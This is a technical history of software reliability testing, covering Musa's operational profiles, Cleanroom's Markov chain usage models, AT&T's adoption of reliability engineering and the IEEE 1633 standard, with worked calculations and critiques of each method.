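Testers use the profile mainly in system testing, where they give each operation test cases in proportion to its share of use. With the probabilities in the table, fax calls get 15% of the test cases. A later version of the example raises the share of fax calls to 17%, so they get 85 of the 500 test cases available for the basic product.

Williams and Musa set the total number of new test cases by comparing the number the project needs with the number its staff time and budget allow. In their figures for Fone Follower, the project needs eight new test cases per thousand lines of code, or 640 for 80,000 lines. The staff have 1,800 hours and take three hours to prepare each test case, so they can prepare 600, while the budget would pay for 800. The project therefore settles for 600, which is close enough to 640 to be acceptable.

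Dividing the 500 test cases purely in proportion to how often each operation occurs would give none to the three rarest. Adding a subscriber, for example, would get 500 × 0.0005 = 0.25 of a test case, which rounds to zero. Williams and Musa therefore set a minimum of one test case per operation.

Critical operations get more. Williams and Musa divide the failure intensity that the project allows for the whole system by the lower one that it allows for the critical operation. They call the result the acceleration factor. Fone Follower may have 100 failures per million calls overall, but recovery from hardware failure may have only 0.025, so the factor is 4,000. Recovery then gets

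500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases.

Two successful runs would be weak evidence about an operation this important, since they are compatible (at 95% confidence) with a failure probability of up to 78%. The strength of the evidence depends on how often testers repeat the cases. In Musa's feature tests, they run each new case once and in isolation. In the load tests that follow, they draw cases at random according to the profile, run many at the same time, and may draw the same case again. If they also multiply recovery's share by 4,000 in the load tests, recovery will make up about 0.4% of runs, or 400 in a test of 100,000. They then have to reweight the results to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

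Choosing the test cases within an operation introduces another error. The StickyMinds article divides the values of each input into equivalence classes, sets of values that the program should process in the same way, and gives every class the same chance of selection. For a fax call, one class of destination is the local calling area. Suppose the other two are long distance and international, and that 80% of real faxes are local, 15% long distance and 5% international. If forwarding fails for 2% of international faxes and never for the others, 0.1% of customers' faxes will fail. Testers who choose the three classes equally often will see 0.67% fail, nearly seven times as many. Equal selection is a sensible way to look for faults when nobody knows the shares, but the tests then follow the profile only down to the level of operations, and the failure rates they produce may be wrong for every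 user.

### Why effort should follow use

Williams and Musa justify allocating effort according to use with a small example. A system has two operations, A with 90% of use and B with 10%. Each contains ten faults. The team has ten hours and needs one hour to find and fix each fault. It wants to reduce the number of usage-weighted faults, counting each remaining fault in proportion to the use of its operation.

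| Hours on A / hours on B | Faults left in A / in B | Usage-weighted faults left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 |
| 9 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 |

By this measure, allocating the hours according to use leaves nearly two thirds fewer problems than splitting them evenly, although ten faults remain in either case.

The result assumes that every fault in an operation is equally likely to cause a failure when that operation runs, although Adams's data from IBM show that faults differ enormously in this respect. It also assumes that repairs are perfect, that no fault affects both operations, and that the team has the right profile. For a customer who uses B 90% of the time, the 9/1 split leaves 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 usage-weighted faults, which is worse than the even split.

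The example also assumes that the last fault in an operation is as easy to find as the first. If that were true, the team should spend all ten hours on A, which would leave 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 usage-weighted fault instead of 1.8. Dividing effort in proportion to use makes sense only if faults become harder to find as fewer remain. If each hour removed a quarter of the faults left in an operation, the best split would be about 8.8 hours on A and 1.2 on B, which is close to the shares of use. If each hour removed half of them, the best split would be about 6.6 and 3.4.

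Musa claims in his 1993 article that if a deadline cuts testing short, a team that has followed the profile will have reached the highest reliability practically achievable in the time. These calculations don't support so strong a claim. Following the profile is a good rule when a team knows how people use the software but not where the faults are or how hard they will be to find. A team that knows something about the faults, for example that all the code in B is new, can do better by using that knowledge as well.

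### Describing more than operations

In *An extended operational profile model* (2004), Gittens, Lutfiyya and Bauer argued that a list of operations and their probabilities describes use too narrowly for most industrial software. For instance, two Fone Follower subscribers might each enter phone numbers once a day, one with a single number and the other with a schedule of 50 that changes every half hour. Their operational profiles would be identical, but if the program fails on schedules with more than 40 entries, the first subscriber will never see a failure and the second will see one every day.

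Musa's method could represent this by making the length of the schedule a key input variable and splitting phone number entry into two operations. But planners must think of the variable beforehand, and they cannot split every operation by every variable that might matter. The objection therefore applies mainly to the common practice of stopping at a list of features. It is stronger for software such as databases and compilers, where a few operations handle a huge variety of data.

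In 2014 Carol Smidts and colleagues published *Software testing with an operational profile*, a survey that classifies the kinds of profile researchers had devised. It sorts them by how they represent use (including their structure and whether they contain scenarios), by where they draw the boundary of the software, and by what else they depend on, such as the code. The boundary determines what counts as a demand. If it encloses all of Fone Follower, a demand is a phone call, but if it encloses only the number database, a demand is a request to look up or change an entry. One phone call may cause several such requests, so the failure probability per request can't be used as the failure probability per call.

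## Cleanroom testing with Markov chain models of use, 1986 to 1995

Musa's method guides where developers spend their effort, but they can write and debug code as they like. In Cleanroom, a process that Harlan Mills and colleagues developed at IBM, developers do not run their own code. They check it by reasoning about it, then pass it to a separate team, which certifies its reliability by running it on randomly drawn samples of use. In *Cleanroom Software Development*, Dyer and Mills (1981) took the name from the controls that keep defects out of high-technology hardware during manufacture.

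### Checking code without running it

*Zero-Defect Software* (Mills, 1993) divides the work among three teams. Specification engineers set out what the software must do and how people will use it, development engineers write the code, and certification engineers test it. The teams build the software in increments, typically of 5,000 to 15,000 lines in the early projects, so testing can begin long before the program is complete.

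Developers verify each part of the program against its specification. Where the program chooses between two branches, for example, they check whether the first branch meets the specification whenever the condition is true, and whether the second does whenever it is false. A group then inspects their reasoning. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, advise developers to simplify any program they find hard to verify.

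Mills gives two reasons for banning debugging. When programmers repair a fault found by debugging, they introduce a new and often deeper one at least 15% of the time. They also tend to change the code until it gives the right output for the input they are testing, which can leave it wrong for other inputs. People make mistakes in verification too, but according to Mills and colleagues these are usually simple blunders. In one early project, developers corrected verified code in about a fifth of the time they needed for debugged code.

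### Certifying a program that keeps changing

If a program stays the same, testers can estimate its mean time to failure by averaging the amount of use between failures. During development, however, each failure leads to a repair, and each repair creates a new version with a different failure rate. Few versions run for long enough to give a good estimate on their own. Currit, Dyer and Mills (1986), in *Certifying the reliability of software*, therefore derived a model that combines the results from successive versions. After c changes to the software, the mean time to failure (MTTF) is

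MTTF = M Rᶜ,

where M is the initial mean time to failure and R is the factor by which each change improves it. If M is 10 uses and R is 1.5, the program will average 577 uses between failures after ten changes. If R is 1.4, it will average only 289.

Musa and Okumoto's model of 1984 has the same assumption in another form, since multiplying the time between failures by 1.5 is the same as cutting the failure intensity by a third. Poore, Mills and Mutchler (1993), in *Planning and Certifying Software*, fit the model by taking logarithms, which gives a straight line:

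log MTTF = log M + c log R.

Analysts can then estimate M and R by linear regression on the logarithms of the observed times and correct for the bias that taking logarithms introduces.

Poore and colleagues applied the model to a program of about 24,000 lines written in Ada, half of them from an existing library. The team certified it in four increments. The first needed 300 test cases, which produced six failures. By the end the team had run 989 test cases and seen 36 failures, and the model predicted a reliability of 0.9978, or about one failure in 470 uses.

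The last version had run only about 100 test cases, all without failure. The team entered this as 200 because the failure-free run had not yet ended. With 90% confidence, 100 successes alone show only that the program averages at least 44 uses between failures. The prediction of 470 depends on the trend across earlier versions, which might not continue if, for example, the last repair introduced a new fault.

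Without such a model, testers need far more evidence. To show at 90% confidence that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, they must run about 2,300 random test cases without a failure. This method also rejects many programs that meet the target. Poore and colleagues calculate that a program averaging 200 uses between failures will fail certification against a target of 100 more than two thirds of the time.

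Mills and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether M and R are exactly right. They suggest that the supplier and the customer agree on the formula in the contract. This would settle whether the supplier had delivered what it promised, but it would not make the prediction more accurate. Mills's own 1993 account is stricter. Any failure invalidates the certificate, and after the repair the testers start again without using their earlier results.

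### Use as a chain of states

All these figures depend on test cases that resemble use. Whittaker and Thomason (1994), in *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, object that existing methods gave each input a single probability, although what people do next depends on what they have already done. They describe use as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The states are situations a user can be in, rather than program modules as in Cheung's model, and each transition is a user action.

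Their example is a menu with five items: select a project, enter data, analyse data, print a report and exit. The middle three do nothing until the user has selected a project. The effect of the Enter key depends on which item the cursor is on and whether a project is selected, so the menu alone has 5 × 2 = 10 states. Further states represent the other screens and the start and end of a session. Modellers can shrink the chain by treating "choose Print Report" as one action, however many arrow-key presses it takes. The menu then needs only two states, but the model no longer represents how users move the cursor.

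A computer generates a test case by starting at the model's starting state and picking each transition at random, using the model's probabilities, until it reaches the end state. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, attach to each transition a script of what a tester or testing program should enter and check.

A smaller chain is enough to show the arithmetic. From a menu, users choose to read (with probability 0.7), edit (0.2) or exit (0.1), and they return to the menu after reading or editing. Let m be the average number of times a user sees the menu in a session. The user sees it once at the start and has a 0.9 chance of coming back each time, so m = 1 + 0.9m, which gives m = 10. An average session therefore contains seven reads and two edits. If a read fails with probability 0.0001 and an edit with probability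 0.001, the expected number of failures per session is

7 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.001 = 0.0027.

If users instead read with probability 0.5 and edit with probability 0.4, an average session contains five reads and four edits, and the expected number of failures rises to 0.0045.

| | Mostly reading | More editing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of read / edit / exit at the menu | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 |
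| Average reads / edits per session | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| Expected failures per 1,000 sessions | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Long-run share of menu / read / edit / exit | 50% / 35% / 10% / 5% | 50% / 25% / 20% / 5% |
| Uncertainty of each menu choice | 1.16 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Typical sessions | about 3,000 | about 12,500 |

### What the chain shows before testing

A state's long-run share is its fraction of all visits over many sessions. In the first chain, an average session has ten visits to the menu, seven to read, two to edit and one to exit, so editing accounts for 2 of 20 visits, or 10%. Poore and Trammell treat these shares as the operational profile. In Musa's method, planners estimate the profile directly, while with a Markov chain they estimate what people do at each step and calculate the profile from that.

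Poore and Trammell advise showing such figures to customers and users, who can often tell whether the figures are plausible even if they could not have supplied the transition probabilities. The calculations also help testers plan. In Whittaker and Thomason's menu example, an average test case has about 20 inputs, with a standard deviation of 16. They estimate that, at five seconds per input, testers would need about 21 minutes to visit every state and 63 minutes to use every transition.

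Entropy measures how unpredictable use is. The entropy of a choice whose options have probabilities p₁, p₂, … is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of one bit, and a step with only one possible outcome has an entropy of zero. The source entropy of a chain is the average entropy of its states, weighted by each state's long-run share of visits. In the first chain, only the menu involves a choice. Its entropy is 1.16 bits and it accounts for half of all visits, so the source entropy is 0.58 bits per step.

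The manual for JUMBL, a tool for analysing usage models, explains how to convert this into a number of typical sessions. Dividing the source entropy by the long-run share of the final state gives the entropy of a whole session, which here is 0.58 / 0.05, or about 11.6 bits. Two to that power is about 3,000, so although the chain can produce infinitely many different sessions, they are about as varied as 3,000 equally likely ones. The second chain has about four times as many typical sessions because its users divide their choices more evenly, so testers will generally need more test cases to get a representative sample.

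Poore and Trammell suggest calculating this before anyone writes code. A design that lets users jump from any task to any other has many more typical sessions than one that groups tasks into modes, and it costs more to test. They think some systems allow so many significant paths that no realistic budget would cover adequate testing.

### Where the probabilities come from

If an earlier version or prototype exists, testers can record what its users do and count the transitions. If users at the menu choose to read 700 times out of 1,000, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.7. When there are no data, Whittaker and Thomason make all the transitions out of a state equally likely, which Poore and Trammell call the mathematically neutral position.

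Equal probabilities are still a strong assumption about use. In the menu example, a third of all choices would be to exit, so an average session would have one read and one edit. Expected failures would be 0.0011 per session, less than half the figure for the users who mostly read. But failures per action would be nearly twice as high, because half the actions would be edits. In *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova found that errors in the transition probabilities have the largest relative effect on the parts of a program that run least often.

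Poore and Trammell recommend recording only what is known about the probabilities, such as that one lies between 0.1 and 0.3 or that one is twice another. Many sets of probabilities may satisfy these constraints, and a computer can choose the set that best meets a further aim, such as making the tests as varied or as cheap as possible. The cheapest tests may fit everything the planners know about use and still differ considerably from actual use.

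As in Cheung's model, the next step depends only on the current state, so a user at the menu who has just made 50 edits is as likely to exit as one who has just arrived. If earlier steps affect what users do next, modellers have to split a state, for example into "menu with unsaved changes" and "menu with no changes". Each split adds states and probabilities to estimate.

Combining different kinds of users in one chain can make testers underestimate how often the software fails. Suppose the program fails whenever someone makes 20 edits in a session. In the first chain, users make two edits on average, and the chance of at least 20 is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. But the average would also be two if four fifths of users never edited and the rest averaged ten edits. About 15% of the editors' sessions, or 3% of all sessions, would then have at least 20 edits. The single chain has the correct average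 number of edits, but testers using it would underestimate these failures by a factor of about 100. Poore and Trammell allow several sets of probabilities for the same states, one for each class of user, which would solve this problem if the modellers knew that the two groups existed.

### The testing chain and when to stop

Whittaker and Thomason record the tests in a second chain, the testing chain. It starts with the same states as the usage model and a count of zero on every transition. Each time a test makes a transition, the tester adds one to that transition's count. Dividing each count by the total for all transitions out of the same state gives relative frequencies, which approach the probabilities in the usage model as failure-free tests accumulate.

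When the program fails, the tester adds a state for that failure to the chain at the point where it occurred. A transition leads from the failure state to the next state in the test if the test can continue, or to the chain's end state if the program has crashed. After a repair, the tester starts a new chain for the new version, and may also keep a cumulative one to follow the whole project.

Testers can estimate reliability as the probability of getting from the start to the end of the testing chain without entering a failure state. Suppose they run 100 sessions of the menu program, with 690 reads, 210 edits and 100 exits, and one edit fails. The estimate is 0.1 / (1 − 0.69 − 0.209), or about 0.99. Unlike the certification model, this calculation makes no assumption about how repairs improve the program. But if no test has failed, the estimate is exactly 1, however few tests there were.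 Poore and Trammell recommend other statistical methods in that case.

Whittaker and Thomason decide when to stop by measuring the distance between the usage chain U and the testing chain T:

D(U, T) = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̂ᵢⱼ).

Here πᵢ is the long-run share of state i in the usage chain, pᵢⱼ is the chain's probability of moving from state i to state j, and p̂ᵢⱼ is the relative frequency of that move in the tests. D is zero if the two chains match exactly, and it is undefined until the tests have used every transition at least once. Whittaker and Thomason generated two series of tests for their menu example, which took 40 and 26 test cases to cover every transition.

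For the 100 sessions above, D would have been about 0.0002 if nothing had failed. The single failed edit raises it to about 0.0009, because only 209 of the 210 edits in the tests led straight back to the menu, while all edits do in the usage model. More successful edits would bring D down again. Testers can stop when D has fallen below a chosen threshold and stayed nearly constant for a long time, because further tests from the same usage model are then unlikely to change the results much.

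A small D means that the tests resemble the usage model, but it is weak evidence that the program is reliable. After 100 sessions without a failure, D would be tiny, but at 95% confidence the results would still be compatible with failures in up to 3% of sessions, about 11 times the true figure in the example. Whittaker and Thomason offer the testing chain as a supplement to reliability models. D also cannot reveal profile error, because the tests come from the same usage model that they are compared with.

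### Results from IBM, NASA and a student experiment

Mills and colleagues report on three early projects: an IBM product for restructuring COBOL programs (40,000 lines), a helicopter flight program for the US Air Force (35,000 lines) and a space-transportation planning system for NASA (45,000 lines). The teams found more than 90% of all defects before first running the code, compared with the usual 60%. Total defects fell by as much as half from an industry average of 50 to 60 per thousand lines, and productivity was at least as high as expected. Testers found only 53 errors in the first 20,000 lines of the COBOL product.

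These comparisons are with typical projects, whose difficulty and staff may have differed. Another early project allows a closer comparison because its developers verified about half of the product's functions and debugged the rest. The verified half accounted for a quarter of the errors and less than 10% of the severe failures. But Mills and colleagues don't say how the verified functions were chosen, and that code may have been easier to write.

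In an experiment at the University of Maryland, 15 teams of three students developed the same message system, ten using Cleanroom and five using a more traditional approach. Mills and colleagues report better productivity and quality with Cleanroom, even though the students were using it for the first time. This is better evidence than the industrial comparisons because all the teams had the same task. However, the programs had only about 800 to 2,300 lines, and student teams may not behave like professional ones.

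Mills also cites three larger successes. The program that ran the data network for the 1980 US census operated for ten months without an observed failure. IBM's Wheelwriter typewriters had millions of users and no detected failures. NASA's roughly 500,000-line space shuttle software had a synchronisation fault that disrupted preparations for the first launch but, according to Mills, no defects in flight. Paul Friday of the US Census Bureau developed the census program, and IBM teams developed the other two. All of them verified their code mathematically. The IBM teams also tested extensively, but Mills does not say that any of the three projects chose tests from a usage model or banned debugging.

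The evidence therefore supports careful specification and verification more strongly than it supports Cleanroom's distinctive testing rules. Cleanroom teams adopted several practices at once, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of usage testing. A usage model may also be valuable for measuring reliability, even if using one does little to improve reliability.

### The dispute over unit testing

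Beizer (1997), in *Cleanroom process model*, agrees with many Cleanroom practices but objects to Cleanroom's attack on every kind of testing except random usage testing. One target is unit testing, the usual practice of running each small part of a program separately before combining the parts. Beizer considers the attack on proper unit testing especially harmful because it has encouraged "dangerous malpractice". Beizer adds that after more than 20 years of advocacy, Cleanroom had still not entered the mainstream, whereas formal inspections and systematic coverage testing had.

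A lecture slide, University of Washington's *Counterclaims [Beizer]*, lists related questions: whether the comparisons with other methods are fair, why anyone should trust reliability models so much, and how developers can obtain good models of use. Good models of use matter more to Cleanroom than to most methods, because a Cleanroom team does no unit tests and has only its verification to protect it if the model neglects an important feature.

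Mills had already answered part of the objection in 1993 by comparing programming with typing. The first typists looked at the keys, and touch typing must have seemed absurd to them, but typists with the right training turned out not to need to look. Mills expected well-trained developers to give up unit testing in the same way. The analogy explains how a strange practice could succeed, but only experience with developers can show whether giving up unit testing works.

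Mills's figure of 15% for faulty repairs is more relevant, but it comes from Adams's work at IBM on products already released to customers. Repairing unfamiliar code in a large product may be riskier than correcting a small routine just after writing it. Cleanroom developers also have to repair the faults that usage tests reveal, when the parts already depend on each other.

Mills also argues from Adams's data that usage testing is about 30 times as effective as coverage testing at increasing the time between failures, a larger advantage than Cobb and Mills had calculated. But a fault that rarely causes failures can matter if its consequences are serious, and a targeted unit test may find one that random tests would almost certainly miss. Verification might find it too, since a reader can notice a mistake on a rarely used path as easily as on a heavily used one, but this depends on the reader.

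Cleanroom's supporters did allow other tests. Mills wanted certain critical cases included with probability 1, however rarely they occur in use. Two years after Beizer's article, Poore and Trammell recommended a first set of tests that covers every transition in the usage model, if the budget allows, along with any tests that contracts or ethics require. They kept these separate from the random sample because only the random tests support conclusions about how the program will perform in use. The same separation would let a team do unit testing first and certify afterwards, since an estimate from random usage tests is valid however the developers removed earlier faults.

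## Reliability engineering at AT&T and the IEEE 1633 standard, 1990 to 2016

Cleanroom required developers to stop running their own code, while software reliability engineering required much less change. Williams and Musa present it as an addition to a project's existing methods, which made it easier for a large company to adopt. By 1989 AT&T was trying it on its own telephone equipment. *A Practical Application of Software Reliability to a Large-Scale Switching System* (1989) describes the start of a study of the 5ESS, a large telephone switch, to measure the software's reliability and monitor its testing before customers received it.

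In May 1991 AT&T approved software reliability engineering as a "best current practice". According to *Software reliability-engineered testing* (1996), a method typically needed documented use on eight to ten projects, with large benefits relative to its cost, before two boards of senior managers examined the case. AT&T approved only five of the 30 methods proposed that year.

### Splitting the profile for an office exchange

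One of the products was Definity, AT&T's private branch exchange (PBX), a switch that connects an organisation's telephones to each other and to the public network. Organisations use PBXs in very different ways, which made it hard to write a single profile for testing. In *Reliability Measurement* (Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues, 1992), William Everett, who helped AT&T projects adopt the new methods, says that some of the major difficulties came from not knowing how to model customers' use or set up suitable test environments, and that few came from the theory.

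*Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) describes a solution from an international PBX project at AT&T's Denver laboratory. Juhlin split the operational profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile. The configuration profile describes how customers set up their exchanges, such as how many telephones they connect and which features they turn on. The usage profile describes how people then use those exchanges. Testers combine the two profiles into a small set of test environments. Each environment must match real customers' setups and usage closely enough for failures in the laboratory to predict failures in the field.

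The split is useful because the two parts change at different speeds. Testers can pick a new kind of call every second, but an exchange may keep the same configuration for months, and setting up another configuration in the laboratory takes time. An exchange with 20 features that can each be on or off has more than a million possible configurations, but a laboratory might have room for only five.

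The overall failure probability is again the sum of each configuration's failure probability, weighted by its share of all calls. Suppose that 80% of exchanges are in hotels and handle 100 calls an hour each, while 20% are in call centres and handle 1,000. Hotels then account for only 29% of calls. If the software fails on 50 calls per million in hotels and 200 per million in call centres, the overall figure is about 157 per million, roughly three times the hotel rate and somewhat below the call-centre rate. Testing the two configurations separately gives each customer a relevant figure, which a single mixed test would not provide.

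With this method, five test exchanges provide evidence about only five configurations, however many calls testers make, and somebody has to choose those five. Millions of test calls could miss a fault that appears only when a customer turns on two unusual features together.

Jensen (1995), in *A software reliability engineering success story*, reports that five years of quality improvements on Definity made customers more satisfied with the product's quality and made development and testing cheaper and quicker. The improvements included statistical testing based on operational profiles, but also incremental development, in which developers build and test a product in stages.

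Incremental development alone could have produced the same results. Testers who receive a product in stages can find faults earlier, when they are usually cheaper to repair, and this may shorten the last round of testing. To separate the effects, AT&T would have needed similar projects that adopted only one of the changes. The Definity results show that costs could fall on a large commercial product that used profile-based testing, but not how much of the saving the testing caused.

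### Dividing a failure budget

Testers use a profile to decide which calls to make, but they need a separate limit on how many may fail. Musa's method sets this limit with a failure intensity objective, the highest failure intensity that the team will accept in the finished product. Musa recommends choosing it by comparing customers' satisfaction with an earlier or similar product against that product's failure intensity, and by studying competing products. Everett argues that a team without such a measure still trades reliability against cost and delivery time, but unconsciously. The product then gets whatever quality fits the budget and schedule.

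Customers don't care which part of a system caused a failure, so planners begin with an objective for the whole system. They subtract the failures they expect from parts they did not write, and the remainder is the objective for the new software. Williams and Musa give this budget for Fone Follower, the call-forwarding service:

| Source of failures | Failures per million calls |
|---|---|
| Telephone network | 95 |
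| Hardware | 1 |
| Operating system | 4 |
| New software | 100 |
| Whole service | 200 |

Addition works because a call fails if any of the four parts fails, and failures are so rare that hardly any call has two. If the parts fail independently, the exact total is 199.99 per million.

Musa's profile for the service has 89,000 calls an hour, so the budget allows about 18 failed calls an hour, half of them due to the new software. About nine calls an hour would still fail even if the software were perfect. Cutting the software's failures from 100 to 50 per million calls would reduce total failures by only a quarter, which customers might not notice.

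The budget also depends on how much people use the service, because some failures depend on elapsed time rather than the number of calls. Hardware that breaks down every 11 hours causes about one failure per million calls at 89,000 calls an hour. A telephone company with a tenth of the traffic would have about ten per million from the same hardware. It would have to buy better hardware, demand more reliable software or accept a higher total failure rate.

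Planners then decide how to reach the software's objective. Williams and Musa start from the failure intensity that the software would have at the beginning of system testing if nobody had reviewed it or built in any fault tolerance (the ability to keep working despite a fault). They divide this by the objective to get the required reduction, which is a factor of 29,000 in their example of an ultrareliable system. Early system testing contributes a factor of 8, and reviews of the requirements, design and code contribute a factor of 2 each. Together these give a factor of 64, so the team still needs a further reduction by a factor of about 453.

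These factors are planning estimates, and their accuracy depends partly on the operational profile. A code review that finds half the faults will halve the failure intensity only if those faults cause half the failures, and Adams's data from IBM give little reason to expect that.

### When to release

During system testing, the team repeatedly estimates the software's current failure intensity with a reliability growth model and divides it by the objective. In Musa's chart for Fone Follower, this ratio is close to 16 early in testing, which he considers normal. Williams and Musa suggest making the estimates weekly when release is more than three months away and daily in the last month. If the ratio is still too high on the planned date, the team can postpone some features, work longer hours or reconsider its balance of reliability, cost and delivery time.

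A substantial rise in the ratio may mean that developers are changing the program without enough control, or only that the mix of tests has changed.

In theory the software is ready when the ratio falls to 1, but Musa waits until it falls to 0.5 to allow for errors in the estimate. For Fone Follower's new software, that means an estimated 50 failures per million calls. Williams and Musa add that variations of the product, such as a Japanese version of Fone Follower, should have ratios not much above 0.5. The product must also work acceptably as part of the larger telephone network, and developers must have resolved the remaining serious failures.

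The margin covers ordinary sampling error only if testers have seen enough failures. Suppose they stop changing the program and see two failures in a period when the objective would allow four. The ratio is 0.5, but at 95% confidence the true value could be as high as 1.6. With six failures where the objective would allow 12, the upper limit drops just below 1. Ralph Brettschneider of Motorola, another contributor to Sheldon and colleagues, considers such confidence limits almost worthless in practice. He thinks test time and other inputs vary so much that an interval accounting for that variation would be too wide to use.

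Profile error can easily exceed the margin. The two users of operations A and B had failure rates that differed by a factor of 25, so a ratio of 0.5 measured with the mostly-A profile would mean a ratio of nearly 13 for the even-split user.

The rule also works poorly for rare, serious failures. James Yu of Bell Laboratories points out in the same discussion that failures such as outages seldom occur during testing, so growth models have too little data on them. A team could therefore meet its overall objective and still know little about how often the whole service will go down.

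### A certification chart for unchanged software

Growth models are for software that developers are repairing. For some acquired components, Musa instead uses a certification test, in which the tester plots each failure on a chart with regions marked "reject", "continue" and "accept". As in the release test of Elliott and colleagues, the tester keeps testing until the results are clear enough for a decision.

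In Musa's example, the objective is four failures per million calls, or one per 250,000 calls on average. Failures occur after 0.1875, 0.3125 and 1.25 million calls. Multiplying these numbers by four converts them into multiples of 250,000 calls, which gives 0.75, 1.25 and 5. The first two failures fall in the "continue" region and the third in the "accept" region.

The boundaries between the regions depend on the risks that the tester is willing to take. One reasonable choice is to treat twice the objective, or eight failures per million, as unacceptable. The tester might then allow a 10% chance of rejecting a component that just meets the objective, and a 10% chance of accepting one that fails twice as often. If failures are a Poisson process, n failures in T intervals are 2ⁿe^(−T) times as likely at eight per million as at four per million. The tester accepts when this ratio falls to 1/9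 and rejects when it rises to 9, which gives the rules

accept if T ≥ 2.20 + 0.69n, and reject if T ≤ 0.69n − 2.20.

| Failure | Million calls | Intervals, T | Accept if T is at least | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 2.89 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 1.25 | 3.58 | Continue |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 4.28 | Accept |

With these risks, the tester cannot reject the component before the fourth failure, because the rejection limit is below zero with fewer failures. At the third failure, the results are about 19 times as likely if the failure rate is four per million calls as if it is eight. After two failures, the acceptance limit is 3.58 intervals, so the tester could have accepted the component at about 0.9 million calls, before the third failure.

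The component can pass at the moment of its third failure because the long failure-free run beforehand outweighs the failure itself. Passing does not prove that a component meets the objective, because one with a true failure rate of 5.8 per million calls has a roughly even chance of passing.

A component with no failures would pass after about 550,000 calls. With an objective of 100 failures per million, it would pass after about 22,000 calls. With an objective of 0.025 per million, the figure Williams and Musa use for Fone Follower's recovery from hardware failure, the test would take about 88 million calls, or six weeks of the service's full traffic.

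Passing a test with calls typical of hotels does not certify a component for call centres. Certifying it separately for five configurations would take at least 2.7 million calls at the original reliability objective, even if it never failed.

### How far the practice spread

Other companies adopted similar methods in the 1990s. *Software reliability engineering study of a large-scale telecommunications software system* describes a framework that Carman, Dolinsky and colleagues built from existing methods for use at Bellcore, a telecommunications research company. Sheldon and colleagues report that some organisations in the US Department of Defense required software reliability measurements by 1992.

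In the same article, Brettschneider says that defects reported per thousand lines of released code at Motorola fell a hundredfold in four years. Brettschneider credits reliability measurement "plus other initiatives", so, as with Definity, the improvement cannot be attributed to measurement alone. The figure is also a count of defects, and Everett warns that such counts are not necessarily a good measure of quality for customers, who notice failures instead.

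Musa reports a late 1997 survey in which half of Microsoft's software development groups, including those for Windows NT and Word, had applied software reliability engineering. The reported benefits were better test coverage, better estimates of how much testing was needed, useful measures for deciding when to ship, and better reviews of specifications, but not fewer failures for customers.

Musa took the survey from a keynote speech by J. Tierney at a software reliability conference, and both speaker and audience had reason to welcome a high figure. It is also unclear how much a group had to do to count. Musa's own maturity model of 1999 shows how much the answer could vary:

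| Level | What a team adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Removes as many faults as time allows |
| 2. Use aware | Builds operational profiles and tests according to them |
| 3. Quality aware | Sets failure intensity objectives and tracks progress towards them |
| 4. Measured | Measures failure intensity after release and certifies some components |
| 5. Optimized | Measures the profile after release and learns from several projects |

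A Microsoft group at any level from 2 to 5 could reasonably have said it applied the method. Musa expects productivity to rise most when a team moves to level 2 and starts to use profiles, but he gives the gains as plus signs rather than measurements.

Musa does not require a team to measure its customers' actual profile until level 5. Teams at lower levels should use field data if they have them, but may rely on estimates. If a level 4 team's product fails more often in the field than in testing, the team may therefore not know whether the profile or the growth model was wrong.

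AT&T's approval of the method is stronger evidence than the Microsoft survey, because managers examined documented results from several projects. But approval required successful projects, so it does not show how many others tried the method and gained little. Everett mentions "some setbacks" at AT&T but could trace none of them to major deficiencies in the theory. The combined evidence shows that several large companies found the practice useful, but it is not enough to estimate how common the practice was across the industry or how many failures it prevented.

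### What IEEE 1633 says about profiles

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards, issued standard 1633, a recommended practice for software reliability, in June 2008 (IEEE, 2008) and approved a revised edition in September 2016. In the revised edition, IEEE (2017) describes the use of its standards as "wholly voluntary" and says that this one is not meant to certify software or development processes. The standard therefore does not require anyone to build an operational profile, although a customer could make compliance a condition of a contract.

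Ann Marie Neufelder chaired the working group for the revision. According to *Advantages of IEEE 1633 Recommend Practices for Software Reliability*, by Neufelder, Wetherholt and colleagues, a team should identify the operational profile during planning, as part of describing its system. Before release, the team should consider how well its tests have covered the requirements and the profile, along with stress tests, code coverage, the removal of defects and its confidence in the reliability estimates. An annex to the standard includes an elevator example from Peter Lakey's *Operational Profile Testing*.

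Covering every operation in a profile is a weaker requirement than sampling operations at the profile's frequencies. A team could cover all 11 Fone Follower operations by running each one once, but those runs would represent a user who adds subscribers as often as they make calls.

Neufelder and colleagues also advise against basing a release decision on growth models alone, partly because these models cannot account for untested parts of the software. This advice is a sensible addition to Musa's ratio, which can be low just because the testing was narrow.

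The 2016 revision added models that predict reliability before testing begins, so the profile is less prominent than in Musa's method. An annex in the earlier edition (IEEE, 2008) already treated failure rates as a function of the development process, on the grounds that a better process leaves fewer faults in the code. Neufelder and colleagues likewise predict the faults first and derive the failure rate from them.

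Such predictions help managers plan because they are available while managers can still change the design or schedule. But converting a number of faults into a failure rate assumes typical faults and typical use, so a customer with unusual needs may see a very different failure rate.

Neufelder and colleagues recommend comparing predicted reliability with actual reliability once the software is in operation. Williams and Musa advise developers to have the product record how customers use it, so that they can measure the actual operational profile and use it for the next release.

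The 2016 edition is still current. IEEE authorised a revision in November 2022, but it remains a draft. IEEE warns that a standard more than ten years old that has not been revised may no longer fully reflect the state of the art, and the 2016 edition reached that age in September 2026.

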